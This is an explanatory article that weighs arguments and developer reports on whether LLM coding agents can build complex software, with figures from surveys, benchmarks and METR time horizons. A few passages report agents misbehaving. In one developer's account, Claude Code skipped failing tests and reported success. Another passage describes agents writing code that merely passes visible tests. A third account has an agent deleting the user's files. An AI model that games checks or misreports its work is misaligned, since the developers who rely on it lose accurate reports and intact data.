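# Can large language models write complex software? What developers' reports and tests show

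## What the claim says, and what counts as nontrivial software

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that continues text. Much of the text it learns from is program code, so it can write programs as well as prose. Many programmers who once used LLMs to write single lines now give them whole tasks. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 survey by the programmers' forum Stack Overflow in which 31% of developers used AI agents, and a smaller follow-up in April 2026 in which 59% did.

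Programmers disagree about how complex a program LLMs can write. Some say LLMs can write only trivial programs, or that a human engineer does the real work on anything substantial. The debate often mixes three questions: whether the result was a complex program, how much of the work people did, and whether anyone can rely on the program and change it afterwards. The same project can do well on one of these and poorly on another.

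### How a language model becomes a coding agent

An LLM by itself only takes in and produces text, which it processes as tokens, whole numbers that stand for words or pieces of words. It keeps no memory between requests, so the software around it must resend the entire conversation each time, as Willison explains in *How coding agents work*. This software, called the harness, also gives the model instructions and a list of tools, carries out the tool calls and determines when to stop. The model and harness together make a coding agent, which can read and edit files, run commands and act on the results in a loop.

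*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from the user's request, the standing instructions and the tool descriptions. The model replies with either a final message or a request for a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a directory. If the model requests a command, the harness runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. One user instruction can lead to hundreds of these steps. Suppose a user wants a search page to stop crashing on empty queries. The agent finds the relevant file, edits it and runs the tests. If the output reads "2 failed, 14 passed", the harness includes that line in the next prompt, and the model uses it to make the next edit.

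Running checks matters a good deal. *Coding agent fundamentals*, a set of lecture slides from UT Austin, reports an experiment in which the company LangChain kept the model fixed and changed only the harness. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, the score rose from 52.8 to 66.5. The largest gain came from requiring the agent to run a verification before finishing. Under the old harness, the agent had reread its code, found it fine and stopped. A failure that looks like a limit of the model may therefore be caused by the harness.

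Another constraint is the context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once. Every opened file and test log uses up some of it. When a conversation grows past a threshold, Codex replaces it with a much shorter version, which Bolin calls compaction. According to Raschka's *Components of A Coding Agent*, harnesses also clip long outputs, drop repeated file reads and keep recent events in more detail than old ones. Large programs do not fit in the window, so an agent works from excerpts and summaries and can lose the reason for an early decision.

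The loop also corrects only errors that something detects. An oracle is anything that can be used to check whether an output is right, such as a test suite or a trusted older program that receives the same inputs. The program may still have errors that the oracle doesn't check for. *Let's talk about LLMs*, a sceptical essay of April 2026, describes how the company Cloudflare used LLMs to rebuild the web framework Next.js. The agents ported the original tests feature by feature but missed one that checked whether a security-relevant component fails safely, although the component still appeared to be covered.

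When an agent can read the tests, it may write code that passes them and does little else. In the crudest case, the code stores the expected answers. Benchmark designers therefore often grade with hidden tests, which the agent never sees while it works.

### Four strengths of the claim

"LLMs cannot write complex software" can mean at least four things, and different evidence bears on each.

The strongest version of the claim is that LLMs can never write complex software because of what they are. The programmer David Abram, whom Willison (2026) quotes, comes close to this. He says the hard parts of the job are understanding systems, debugging and designing architectures, and that LLMs can solve none of them because they do not understand the system and "don't choose". A single complex program that was truly a model's work would refute this impossibility claim. Failures cannot establish it,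 because a later model might succeed, so it has to be supported by an argument about how such models work.

A more careful claim is that no model now available can do it. Conrad Irwin makes this kind of claim in *Why LLMs Can't Build Software*, an essay for the software company Zed, where he adds "at least for now". The same single program would refute it, but here failures do count in its favour. If the best models of a given month fail a fair test, the claim is true of that month, but it needs testing again with the next models.

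The human-in-charge claim is that LLMs can contribute to complex software, but only if an engineer directs them. A project directed by an engineer therefore can't refute it, even if the LLM writes a million lines of code. Refuting it requires an unattended run that produces a complex, working program, and a record of what people supplied beforehand, for reasons explained below. In an unattended run, the agent gets a goal and an environment, then no human help until it stops.

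Finally, the reliability claim is that LLMs may produce such programs, but not consistently enough for software that people depend on and change. Miroslaw Staron, a professor of software engineering, advises in *Junior Architects with Shaky Logic* that LLMs are effective for small functions and routine algorithms, but that critical production code still needs rigorous human validation. The reliability claim is about how often LLMs succeed, so a single success or failure can't settle it. Useful evidence would be either a large number of attempts with every failure counted, or a long record of a program in use, preferably compared with the record of similar software written by people.

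An average success rate can hide tasks on which an agent is dependable. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, describes how an agent built on the 2025 model GPT-5 performed on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours. Its overall success rate was near one half, but it always succeeded at about a third of the tasks, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

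One unattended success with a complex program would refute the impossibility, present-day and human-in-charge claims, but not the reliability claim. People often switch between these claims when they argue. Someone defending the impossibility claim may respond to a large program by saying that an engineer guided the work, and to an unattended run by saying that nobody would put the result into production. Both replies may well be correct, but each defends a weaker claim than the impossibility claim.

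### Five measures of nontrivial software

Whether large language models can write complex software depends on what "complex" means. *Challenges and Paths Towards AI for Software Engineering* (Gu, Jain and colleagues, 2025) rates the scope of a coding task separately from its logical complexity. Five measures cover most of what programmers mean when they call a program nontrivial.

*Size in lines* is the easiest measure to count and to inflate. An agent's program may be long partly because the agent wrote it badly. In Wu and colleagues' survey of 203 users of coding agents, 65% had noticed code becoming more complex, bloated or hard to maintain over time.

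METR measures a task's length by the time a skilled person would need to do it. For most of its tasks, METR pays professionals to do the work and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. These people are new to the code, so a "two-hour task" means two hours for a newcomer. A long task must also be a single connected piece of work. A thousand separate one-hour problems still count as one-hour tasks because a thousand people could each do one, whereas a long debugging job, in which each fix exposes the next fault, cannot be divided that way.

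The measure has limits for both short and long tasks. Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two. Extending a time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. METR warned in May 2026 that its figures above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. It has since added far longer tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

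*Number of interacting parts* means how many other places in the code a change can affect. Gu and colleagues note that a seemingly small restructuring can spread across an entire codebase, which makes it laborious even when the logic is simple.

*How much of the design the specification leaves open* concerns decisions more than labour. A specification defines what a program must do, and it may be a document, a test suite or an existing program to imitate. A request for "something our sales team will use" leaves nearly everything undecided. METR chose tasks with clear success criteria, so a high score on them is little evidence of how well a model handles open design. Its newer tests cover slightly more open-ended work. Newsroom America reports that METR had models design new AI evaluations and that its staff found none of the designs useful.

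*Life in use* is how long people run a program and how much they change it. *Let's talk about LLMs* takes two indicators from the DORA report, an industry study of software delivery. The change fail rate is the share of releases that need immediate intervention, and the rework rate is the share that are unplanned and result from an incident. A newly finished program has no score on either yet.

The measures often disagree, as three small cases show.

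| Program | Lines | Skilled person's time | Interacting parts | Design left open | Life in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated lookup table | 50,000 | Perhaps an hour | Almost none | Almost none | Often long, but nobody edits it by hand |
| Lock-free queue | 300 | Perhaps weeks | Few parts, very many orderings | Behaviour fixed, method open | Long; other programs rest on it |
| TOML parser | From several hundred to a few thousand | Perhaps days | Few | Almost none | Long; build tools rest on it |

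A short script generates the table, which might list the properties of every character in the world's alphabets. The table looks large only because of its line count.

A lock-free queue is the reverse case. It lets several threads (strands of a program that run at the same time) add and remove items without any of them locking the others out. It is difficult to write because the code has to be right for every order in which the threads' steps can occur. Two threads of ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways, and three such threads in more than five trillion. A test run samples only a few of these orders, so passing a test suite is weak evidence that the code is correct. Gu and colleagues put large thread-safe concurrent programs in their highest class of logical complexity.

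The parser reads TOML, a format for configuration files. TOML has a published specification, public tests and many existing implementations, any of which may have been in a model's training data. Writing a TOML parser demonstrates careful implementation and almost nothing about design, yet a fault in the parser can stop other people's software from building. A C compiler is also specified in advance, but it is far larger and its parts depend on one another. Describing where a program stands on each measure is therefore more informative than calling it trivial or nontrivial.

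### When "trivial" moves

The claim can't be tested if "trivial" is redefined to include whatever a model has done. Suppose a model writes a TOML parser, and a sceptic replies that parsers were always trivial. A model then writes a compiler, and the sceptic calls compilers trivial too because they are well documented. Under this definition, the claim stays true whatever models write, so it can't be used to predict what they will be able to write.

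The remedy is to rate a program before the attempt, on measures that do not depend on who wrote it, and to change the rating afterwards only if evidence about that task shows it was easier than it looked. For example, a near-copy of the solution may have been in the training data. If the parser was serious work when a person wrote it, the fact that a model can now write it does not change its size or use.

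Enthusiasts have a similar way to dismiss contrary evidence. *Let's talk about LLMs* complains that they answer every disappointing study by saying it used older models. That reply is legitimate when newer models have done better on the same kind of work. Without such results, it protects the optimistic view from any evidence against it.

### Degrees of autonomy

How much a person did is separate from how hard the program was. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define autonomy as how far an agent is designed to operate without user involvement. They rank it by the user's role, from operator (least autonomy) through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer (most). They treat autonomy as a design choice, so even a very capable agent has little of it if it must consult the user before each action. The fact that a person steered an agent through a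 project therefore does not show that the agent needed steering.

The survey by Wu and colleagues also suggests that close supervision reflects the supervisor's habits at least as much as the kind of work. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in how much autonomy they reported granting, while differences between activities such as testing and planning explained only 2.1%. However, most of the variation remained unexplained, and the respondents were not a representative sample.

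One drawback of judging software projects on a single scale of automation is that it combines contributions that can come from different people or models. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) proposed a model of automation that separates functions such as gathering information and making a decision. For software, it is useful to separate the goal, the specification, the tests, the corrections and the decision to ship.

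| Degree | Goal | Specification | Tests | Corrections | Decision to ship |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestion | Person | Person | Person | Person | Person |
| Steered development | Person | Person, often with the agent | Both | Person, step by step | Person |
| Delegated tasks | Person | Person, task by task | Both | Agent within a task, person between tasks | Person |
| Unattended run | Person | Person or an existing program, beforehand | Supplied beforehand, or agent | Agent | Person |
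| Unattended delivery | Person | As in an unattended run | As in an unattended run | Agent | Agent, within a person's rules |

The entries for specification and tests need the most care. An agent that rewrites a program with ten years of tests may run for days without help, but people did much of the thinking in those ten years. An agent that starts from one paragraph and writes its own tests gets far less from people and has a much less reliable way to check its code. Both runs are unattended, but only the second tests the agent's design decisions.

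The most common reasons Wu and colleagues' respondents gave for stepping in to correct an agent were that it had misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%), or changed more than requested (51%). A person who redirects an agent for these reasons supplies part of the specification, even if the message is one line long and the agent writes all the code.

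The decision to ship is the last one handed to the agent. *Soei* (2026) proposes a way to record the evidence behind agents' work. Under this proposal, an agent could merge and deploy code unattended only if signed records showed where each piece came from and the permission was withdrawn automatically after a regression, when something that used to work fails. When a person keeps the decision, they may check less than the word "approval" suggests. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 61% of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code often approved at least one type of agent action, such as running a command or reading a file, without looking at it closely.

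## Arguments that language models cannot build complex software

Sceptics mostly use five arguments, two of them from 1980s essays about human programmers. Most of the five support a claim weaker than "language models cannot build complex software".

### Keeping two mental models

In August 2025 Conrad Irwin, writing for Zed, argued that LLMs cannot arrive at a correct program beyond a certain complexity. He based this on what he had noticed while interviewing software engineers. Good engineers, he says, work in a loop. They form a mental model of the requirements, write some code, form a second model of what the code actually does, and then compare the two and change either the code or the requirements. The comparison only works if both models stay accurate. Irwin holds that LLMs cannot keep them accurate because they are bad at noticing missing context, give too much weight to whatever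 came last in the context window, and invent details.

Irwin grants that LLMs write code well and can run tests and add logging. But he argues that when a test fails, an engineer uses their mental model to decide whether the code or the test is wrong, while an LLM guesses and sometimes deletes everything and starts again.

The argument depends on the doubtful premise that both models have to exist inside the LLM. A test records part of the requirements in a form that a computer can check, and running it shows part of what the code does. Engineers also had tools for comparing such models long before LLMs. *Rasoi* (2026), a paper on reviewing agents' changes, describes software reflexion models, which compare a developer's high-level picture of a system with the structure found in its source code and show where they differ. An agent can keep written notes for the same purpose, and a harness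 can pass the code to a separate reviewing agent.

Whether notes help seems to depend on the model. In *Theory of Code Space*, Sapunov (2026) generated small Python codebases of 27 to 30 modules and let agents explore them with a budget of 20 actions, such as opening a file. After every third action, the agent had to write down a map of which modules depended on which. Sapunov scored the maps from 0 to 1, penalizing wrong and missing connections. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.68 when its earlier maps stayed in the context window and 0.54 when it wrote only a final one. The best simple rule-based program scored 0.58. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, keeping the maps made almost no difference to this score but helped the model find the codebase's design rules. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 12 correct connections from one map to the next, which is the fault Irwin describes, but the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash never lost any.

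These results are preliminary and come from single runs, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested. Even so, a fault that one LLM has and another lacks is hard to attribute to LLMs in general. The same applies to the complaint in *Just a Little More Context Bro, I Promise, and It'll Fix Everything*, a blog post that restates Irwin's argument. It contrasts people, who revise and simplify a mental model, with LLMs, whose users keep adding text. GPT-5.3-Codex did draw worse maps when it received every file at once (0.46) than when it chose files one by one, but Gemini 2.5 Flash did better with all the files.

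LLMs seem worse at comparing code with its requirements when they only read the code. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) tested five LLMs on judging whether code met a written requirement. They tended to find faults in correct code, and more detailed prompts could make this worse. An agent that also runs the program has better evidence for this judgment.

Irwin's argument supports only the claim that language models cannot build complex software today, since he calls the faults "hopefully not insurmountable". If he is right, agents should increasingly undo their own work and fail to reach a working program as the number of interacting parts grows. He gives no figure for the complexity at which this starts, so anyone testing the prediction has to choose one beforehand.

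### A theory that documents cannot hold

Naur's *Programming as Theory Building* (1985) argued that the main product of programming is the programmers' understanding, and that code and documents are by-products. Naur called this understanding a theory, a word he took from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Someone has a theory of an activity if they can do it well and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it.

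Programs have to change because the world around them does. Naur argued that to make a change well, a programmer must see how the new demand resembles something the program already does. He held that no list of criteria can capture such resemblances, just as none can capture the likeness between two faces or two tunes. In his view, documents therefore cannot contain the theory, and newcomers acquire it only by working alongside people who have it. He considered a program dead once its team breaks up, even if it still runs and gives useful results. He called rebuilding the theory from documentation alone "strictly impossible".

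His main evidence was a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a machine can run. Group A had written a good one. Group B wanted to extend it to a slightly larger language and received the full annotated code, long written design discussions and personal advice. In several major cases, group B still proposed patches that would have destroyed the compiler's simple structure. Members of group A saw the problem at once and suggested simple solutions within the existing design. Other programmers later took over group B's compiler without that advice. About ten years on, the original structure was still visible, but programmers had added so much to it that it was no longer useful.

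*A Literate Programming Environment for Human and Machine Agents* (2026) applies this to coding agents. Using a model does not change what it has learned, so the model cannot acquire the theory, and the programmer has to hold it. Written notes are a weaker reply here than they were to Irwin, because group B had excellent notes. An agent might still recover the theory from the program's structure, if the structure expressed it. *Holding A Theory*, a critical essay about Naur, notes with some disappointment that he did not think it did.

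Naur was arguing against the idea that programmers could work by following explicit rules, but an LLM does not work from a list of explicit rules either. Neural networks recognise faces although nobody has written down the criteria, so they may be able to recognise other resemblances that nobody can define. Ryle's standard also concerns what someone can do. If an agent could explain each part of a program, justify it and fit new demands into the existing design, it would be hard to say what theory it lacked. Naur assumed that only people could do this, and in 1985 he had no reason to consider anything else. He also softened his own conclusion a few lines later, when he described reviving a dead program as "at best costly".

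Naur's essay does not rule out an LLM writing a complex program. Group B got the compiler it wanted, and a dead program can run for years. The argument supports the reliability claim, particularly for software that people keep changing. It also supports the human-in-charge claim for anyone who accepts that only people can hold a theory. If the argument is right, a program's structure will decay over successive changes when nobody who understands the design is in control. Studies of maintenance can check this, but they need a human comparison, because human programmers spoiled group A's design. Naur advised throwing away a dead program's code and letting a new team solve the problem afresh. That advice becomes easier to follow if agents make rewriting much less work.

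### Deciding what to build

In *No Silver Bullet*, Brooks (1986) divided the difficulties of software into essential and accidental ones. Essential difficulties are inherent in working out a precise and detailed set of interlocking concepts and testing whether they are the right ones. Accidental difficulties come from the means of expression, such as an awkward programming language or a slow machine. Brooks believed that most of the remaining work was essential, and that the hard thing is "deciding what to say, not saying it".

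If accidental work takes up a share *a* of all effort, removing it can speed up the whole job by a factor of at most 1/(1 − *a*). If *a* is one half, the job can become at most twice as fast. A tenfold gain requires *a* to be at least nine tenths.

In *Let's talk about LLMs* (April 2026), James Bennett applies Brooks's argument to LLMs, comparing them with what Brooks called automatic programming, the generation of a program from a statement of the problem. Bennett also cites an older rule of thumb from Brooks that coding takes only one sixth of the time spent on a software task. An LLM that cut coding time to zero would then make the task only 1.2 times faster. In his own work, Bennett spends most of his time finding out what people want, writing specifications, and trying prototypes on users. He suspects that in many mature fields, removing every remaining accidental difficulty would not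 even double productivity.

The arithmetic is correct, but it applies only to tools that do none of the essential work. Brooks counted specification, design and testing as essential. An agent that plans a program's structure and tests it is attempting some of that work, whether or not it does it well. Bennett anticipates this objection, arguing that the case for LLMs rests almost entirely on how fast they produce code. That fairly described much of the enthusiasm for LLMs, but it does not establish what agents can do.

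Brooks also gave a reason to expect some help with the essential part. He thought clients could not specify a modern program correctly before they had tried some versions of it, so he recommended building quick prototypes. If an agent can produce a prototype in an hour, the client can try several and reject them. Brooks accepted that automatic programming worked for a few problems, such as sorting, which have few parameters and well-understood methods of solution, but he found it hard even to imagine how it could spread to ordinary software. LLMs now generate ordinary software from plain descriptions every day.

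Brooks's argument is about productivity. People face essential difficulty too, so it doesn't by itself imply that an LLM must fail where a person succeeds. To support the claim that a human must stay in charge, a sceptic also has to show that LLMs cannot do essential work, which is the point in dispute. Brooks's argument does imply that productivity gains on whole projects should stay below tenfold however fast LLMs write code, and that agents should do much better when somebody else has already decided what to build.

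### What a short request leaves out

Fang-Pen Lin, a programmer with two decades of experience, makes a related argument from information theory in *No, LLM is not going to replace software engineers, here's why* (March 2026). Lin's example is a request for a login page with a blue button and a second security check. The request doesn't specify which shade of blue, or whether the check should use a fingerprint, a text message or a hardware key. Each detail specified rules out some possible programs, and a short request specifies very few. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, proved that no code can in general store a message in fewer bits than the information it contains. Lin concludes that the missing details must come from somewhere, and that an LLM not given them will produce the most likely version, which may not be the one the user had in mind.

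Thirty independent yes-or-no decisions allow for about a billion different login pages, and a serious program involves far more than thirty. But the model needs only the information it doesn't already have. Suppose a program involves 1,000 yes-or-no decisions, and the usual choice suits the user in 95% of them. Each decision then carries about 0.29 bits of information instead of one. An agent that always makes the usual choice gets 950 right without being told anything, and somebody has to find and correct the other 50. If the user has no preference about some of those, fewer need correcting.

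Lin accepts that conventions, libraries and phrases such as "make it like Stripe checkout" can replace some of the detail in a specification. In *Bootstrapping Coding Agents*, Monperrus (2026) had an LLM write a 926-word specification for a coding agent. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, built a working agent from it, and that agent then built another from the same text. The specification left out most of the decisions, but the model could fill them in because coding agents are a familiar kind of program. Its guesses would be worse for a program with unusual rules.

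An existing program can supply far more than a convention can, especially if it comes with tests. Lin explains several well-known programs built by agents this way, including a C compiler, because people had already written test suites that defined the behaviour in detail. The developers of the database SQLite keep some of their most important tests secret, and Lin thinks publishing them would make the program much easier to copy.

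The remaining way for an agent to learn what the user wants is to ask. Twenty well-chosen yes-or-no questions can distinguish about a million alternatives, so good questions could make up for a very short request. But the agent has to know what to ask, and the user has to know the answer. Wu and colleagues' respondents most often stepped in because an agent had misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction, which suggests that agents often guess when they should ask. And if Brooks is right about clients, users can't answer some questions until they have tried a version of the software.

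Requirements such as security and speed are harder to convey in any of these ways. The instruction "Build a secure system" gives the agent almost no guidance, although security affects every part of the program. Lin adds that engineers often don't record their reasons. A programmer may have chosen a slower system call because some customers run an old version of Linux, without noting this in the code.

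A human engineer given the same one-line request lacks the same information but can ask people for it. Lin thinks LLMs are poor at discovering requirements this way, but that is a claim about present agents and does not rest on Shannon's theorem. The information argument supports one form of the human-in-charge claim, that people must supply whatever the defaults get wrong. Those people need not be engineers or direct the agent step by step, and they may have done their part years earlier by writing tests. The argument sets no limit on the size of a program that has a full specification. Two easily checked predictions follow from it: several agents given the same short brief will differ on the details it leaves open, and results will improve as more of the requirements are put into tests.

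### Errors that accumulate

The computer scientist Yann LeCun argued in 2023 that small errors make a long enough output almost certain to go wrong. If an LLM gets each token wrong with probability *e*, the probability that all *n* tokens are correct is (1 − *e*)^*n*, which shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) gives this formula and notes that it holds tightly only if the errors are independent.

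Suppose a coding agent works in steps, such as edits or commands, and each step succeeds 99% of the time, independently of the others. If a single error ruins the program, the chance that 500 steps all succeed is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%. Now suppose the agent writes code no better than before, but checks catch and repair 95% of its errors before they do any harm. The chance of a lasting error at each step falls from 1% to 0.05%, and the chance of finishing 500 steps without one rises to 0.9995^500, or about 78%.

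Is 95% realistic? A good test suite may reach it for some kinds of error, but LLM reviewers seem to fall well short. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, a small study by a single author, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of work, a third of them code and the rest tutorials and presentation scripts. Two separate reviews by the model that had written them found 43% of the errors. One review by that model and one by another developer's model found 57%. If those rates applied to the 500-step example, it would look like this:

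| Checks | Errors caught and repaired | Chance that all 500 steps end up right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.7% |
| Two reviews by the same model, at Song's rate | 43% | 6% |
| Reviews by two different models, at Song's rate | 57% | 11% |
| One check as in the example | 95% | 78% |
| Two such checks with independent misses | 99.75% | 99% |

Making each step more reliable helps as much as improving the checks. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) rearranged the formula to calculate how many steps a task can have before the chance of success drops to one half. The answer is ln(0.5)/ln(*p*), where *p* is the success rate per step. At 99% that is about 69 steps, and at 99.9% about 693, so an improvement of less than one percentage point makes the feasible task ten times longer.

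All these figures assume that errors are independent, an assumption that fails in at least three ways. First, one error can lead to others. Sinha and colleagues gave models a simple job, keeping a running total of numbers looked up in a list, and planted wrong answers in the record of earlier turns. The more wrong answers the record contained, the more mistakes the models made by the hundredth turn. Larger models had the same problem, but models trained to reason before answering did not. In a separate test with no planted errors, GPT-5 could carry out more than 2,100 steps in a single reply.

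Errors also cluster in particular tasks. Suppose an agent never errs on half of all projects and succeeds at 98% of steps on the other half. It still averages 99% per step, but it completes about 50% of 500-step projects, compared with 0.7% if every step carried the same 1% risk of error. In METR's tests, GPT-5 always solved some long tasks and always failed others, which fits clustered errors better than a constant risk at every step.

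The third failure of independence makes things worse, because a check may miss the same errors that the agent tends to make. The last row of the table assumes that two checks miss different things. If they miss the same things, the second adds nothing and the chance stays at 78%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that different models do share errors, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. The research reviewed in *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) suggests that tests written by LLMs also tend to reflect the errors of the model that wrote them, while people's errors are more varied. An agent that has misread a requirement will probably write a test that repeats the misreading.

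In its simplest form, the argument assumes that an agent's risk of failure stays constant throughout a task, so doubling the task's length should square the chance of success. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) calculated that an agent should then succeed 80% of the time on tasks about a third as long as those on which it succeeds 50% of the time. METR's original study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), had found that the tasks needed to be four to six times shorter. Ord later dropped the assumption of constant risk and concluded that the risk falls as a task goes on. But *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proved that curves of success rate against task length cannot show this, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant risk, can produce the same curve as a risk that falls within every task.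 Repeated runs of the same task provide better evidence. In an earlier release of METR's data, such runs counted against a constant or falling risk for five frontier models, under assumptions that the data cannot verify. In a later release, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human completion times.

Accumulating error therefore supports the reliability claim, but it would support impossibility only if nothing could catch the errors. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a case in which voting caught them. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves discs between pegs, with 20 discs and a solution of more than a million moves. The researchers had LLMs choose each move separately and settled every choice by a vote among repeated answers, and the run finished without a mistake. Voting works there because each move is tiny and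 has one right answer, which is true of few decisions in a large program.

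## Reports from developers who direct an agent step by step

Developers' accounts of their own projects are a first way to check these arguments. Many describe steered development, in which a person directs the agent step by step and judges the results.

### A month of work on a live product

The founder of iximiuz Labs, who writes as iximiuz, gives one of the most detailed accounts. The site offers tutorials and online practice machines for engineers. In January 2026 the founder overhauled and extended it with Claude Code, running the model Opus 4.5. The code had taken three years to reach about 100,000 lines. A month later it had about 150,000, and AI had written most of the additions. The founder, who had programmed professionally for more than 15 years, usually ran one agent at a time and proofread its changes.

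One of the new features was a profile page for each of the site's authors. The public page took a couple of prompts and perhaps half an hour. Authors also needed a private dashboard for editing their details, and the founder asked for this as a product owner would, with detailed requirements for what authors could see and do but nothing about the implementation. Claude Code produced about 2,000 lines that seemed to work. The founder found a dozen problems in them, including these:

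- The site had stored one link per author and now needed to store several. Claude Code missed about a fifth of the places that used the old field. It also added a confusing extra field to the database, where mistakes are hardest to undo.
- It did not check the links for embedded scripts, so an author could have planted code that ran in visitors' browsers.
- The founder had explicitly asked for unique nicknames. The database rule for this clashed with old records that had no name, so Claude Code skipped the relevant tests and reported success.

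The founder then described every fault in one prompt of 500 to 750 words and let the agent run alone again, but it fixed almost none of them properly. The founder discarded the whole change and took the issues one at a time, telling Claude Code exactly what to do about each. This worked well. The feature took two full working days, compared with an estimated week or more by hand.

The founder's knowledge of the code mattered most when the request did not specify the design. On another page, a filter bar and the list it controlled had to become separate parts that still shared data. Claude Code tried two arrangements that could not work with the page's layout. The founder, who had used the web framework Vue for years, told it to use a composable, a piece of shared logic that both parts can call wherever they sit on the page. Claude Code then finished in minutes. This resembles Naur's compiler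 example, in which the original team saw at once how a new requirement fit the existing design.

Some of the founder's help did not depend on such knowledge. The site kept its files in storage that followed Amazon's conventions, and the founder wanted to support Google's storage too. The task was small and exactly defined, and a thorough test suite already existed, but Claude Code and Codex both failed after hours of work. ChatGPT agreed that Google's service could not support the necessary encryption. The founder had never used that service but doubted the answer. The next day, the founder solved the problem by changing the order of the steps. The founder first asked for a simpler version without encryption, got one quickly, and then asked Claude Code to add the encryption, which took only a few small changes.

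### Three reports from August and September 2026

In *Updating a side project with AI in 275 commits*, Hoyt (2026) describes turning a wedding gift registry into a builder for wedding websites. Hoyt, an experienced web developer who had been sceptical of AI, used Claude Code with Opus 5 for most of the coding. The work took about 10 full days and 275 commits, or saved sets of changes. Hoyt wrote the first version of the server and several other pieces by hand, partly to show the agent what good code looked like, and then asked for one feature at a time in a few sentences. After each one, Hoyt reviewed the code and tried the feature in a browser, but by the end Hoyt only skimmed the tests.

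The agent made some crude mistakes. Several times it deleted Hoyt's test photos by running a delete command with an empty variable. But it moved the old gift registry to a quite different architecture almost perfectly at the first attempt. The old registry already defined what the new one had to do, so this fits the earlier argument that agents do better when an existing program supplies the details. The site is live and takes payments.

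Jorge Manrubia, a programmer at 37signals, the company behind the project-management tool Basecamp, supervised less closely. Basecamp's 12-year-old code had several systems for splitting lists into pages and for dragging items around the screen. Manrubia wanted to replace them with a common design, as he explains in *Oh my craft!* (2026). Claude Opus asked him questions, divided the job into tasks and worked through them all. Fable, another Claude model, then reviewed the code, and Codex searched it for further faults.

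Manrubia tested dozens of screens by hand only after that. He found minor visual bugs, which the agent fixed. He had expected to correct a lot of the code, but asked only for small stylistic changes. The job took a week, and he estimates that it would once have taken several months. The company had not yet done its own quality checks when he wrote, so his account does not cover how the new code behaved in use.

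The largest of the three is a new part of Paint.NET, an image editor for Windows that Rick Brewster has developed for more than 20 years. To run on Linux, Paint.NET needed a replacement for Direct2D, Microsoft's library for drawing two-dimensional graphics. In a statement that Willison (2026) quotes, Brewster says that Claude wrote a replacement of 180,000 lines. The rest of Paint.NET has about 700,000 lines. According to Brewster's announcement, Claude had the replacement working in about three weeks and compared the replacement's output with that of the real Direct2D as it worked.

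Brewster did not thoroughly review most of the new code because there was too much of it. But he often stepped in to correct how the code tracked which resources were still in use and to reject some bad design decisions. He published the result as an experimental feature and warned that it was not ready for production. Within days, outsiders were running it. UbuntuHandbook's *Paint.NET Adds Initial Linux Support, How to Try Out in Ubuntu* (2026) gives instructions tested on Ubuntu.

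### Failures from 2025

In August 2025 Al Sweigart, who writes programming books, tried to make small desktop applications with ChatGPT 5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. He acted as though he could not program, so he could ask a model to fix a bug but could not tell it how. His experiments tested what the models could do without an engineer. *Vibe Coding Failures* (Sweigart, 2025) gives the prompts and results for eight applications that never worked properly.

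All eight programs would be small. The circular maze had unreachable areas and broken controls. In the family tree editor, no model managed to draw a second person. The abacus moved the wrong beads and sometimes showed a negative number. A geography quiz needed an outline of Africa, but the models drew a potato-like shape. Sweigart noticed that the models did worst on programs that were slightly unusual, that depended on shapes and positions, or that resembled something more common. For example, they tended to write Pong when asked for pinball.

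He does not mention giving the models any way to see the windows they had drawn. That may have mattered, since Hoyt found that Claude got much better at page layout once it could take its own screenshots.

Nobody seems to have published a rerun of the eight prompts with newer models. Sweigart presented several of the same failures again in *Failed Experiments in Vibe Coding*, a talk at PyTexas 2026. In July 2026 he tried a different set of programs with Claude Opus 4.8. *Vibe Coded Games Experiments* (Sweigart, 2026) lists 20 kinds of game as successful, including Tetris and Asteroids, and nine as less successful, including Sokoban and Lode Runner. None of the games was close to commercial quality, and he declined to draw conclusions because many of the weaker ones looked salvageable.

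Willison (2026) provides better evidence that the visual weakness has shrunk. In August, he gave Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol, a short premise about thieving raccoons. It worked for 52 minutes, at an estimated cost of $23.28, and produced a playable 3D game in which the raccoons steal a golden sardine from a museum. Each raccoon also had a giant eyeball floating over its head, which Codex had missed even though it checked screenshots. Willison asked why the spheres were there and then told it to fix them. Someone who cannot program could have done the same, so the game would have passed under Sweigart's rule. But the task differs from Sweigart's eight, and Willison chose it himself.

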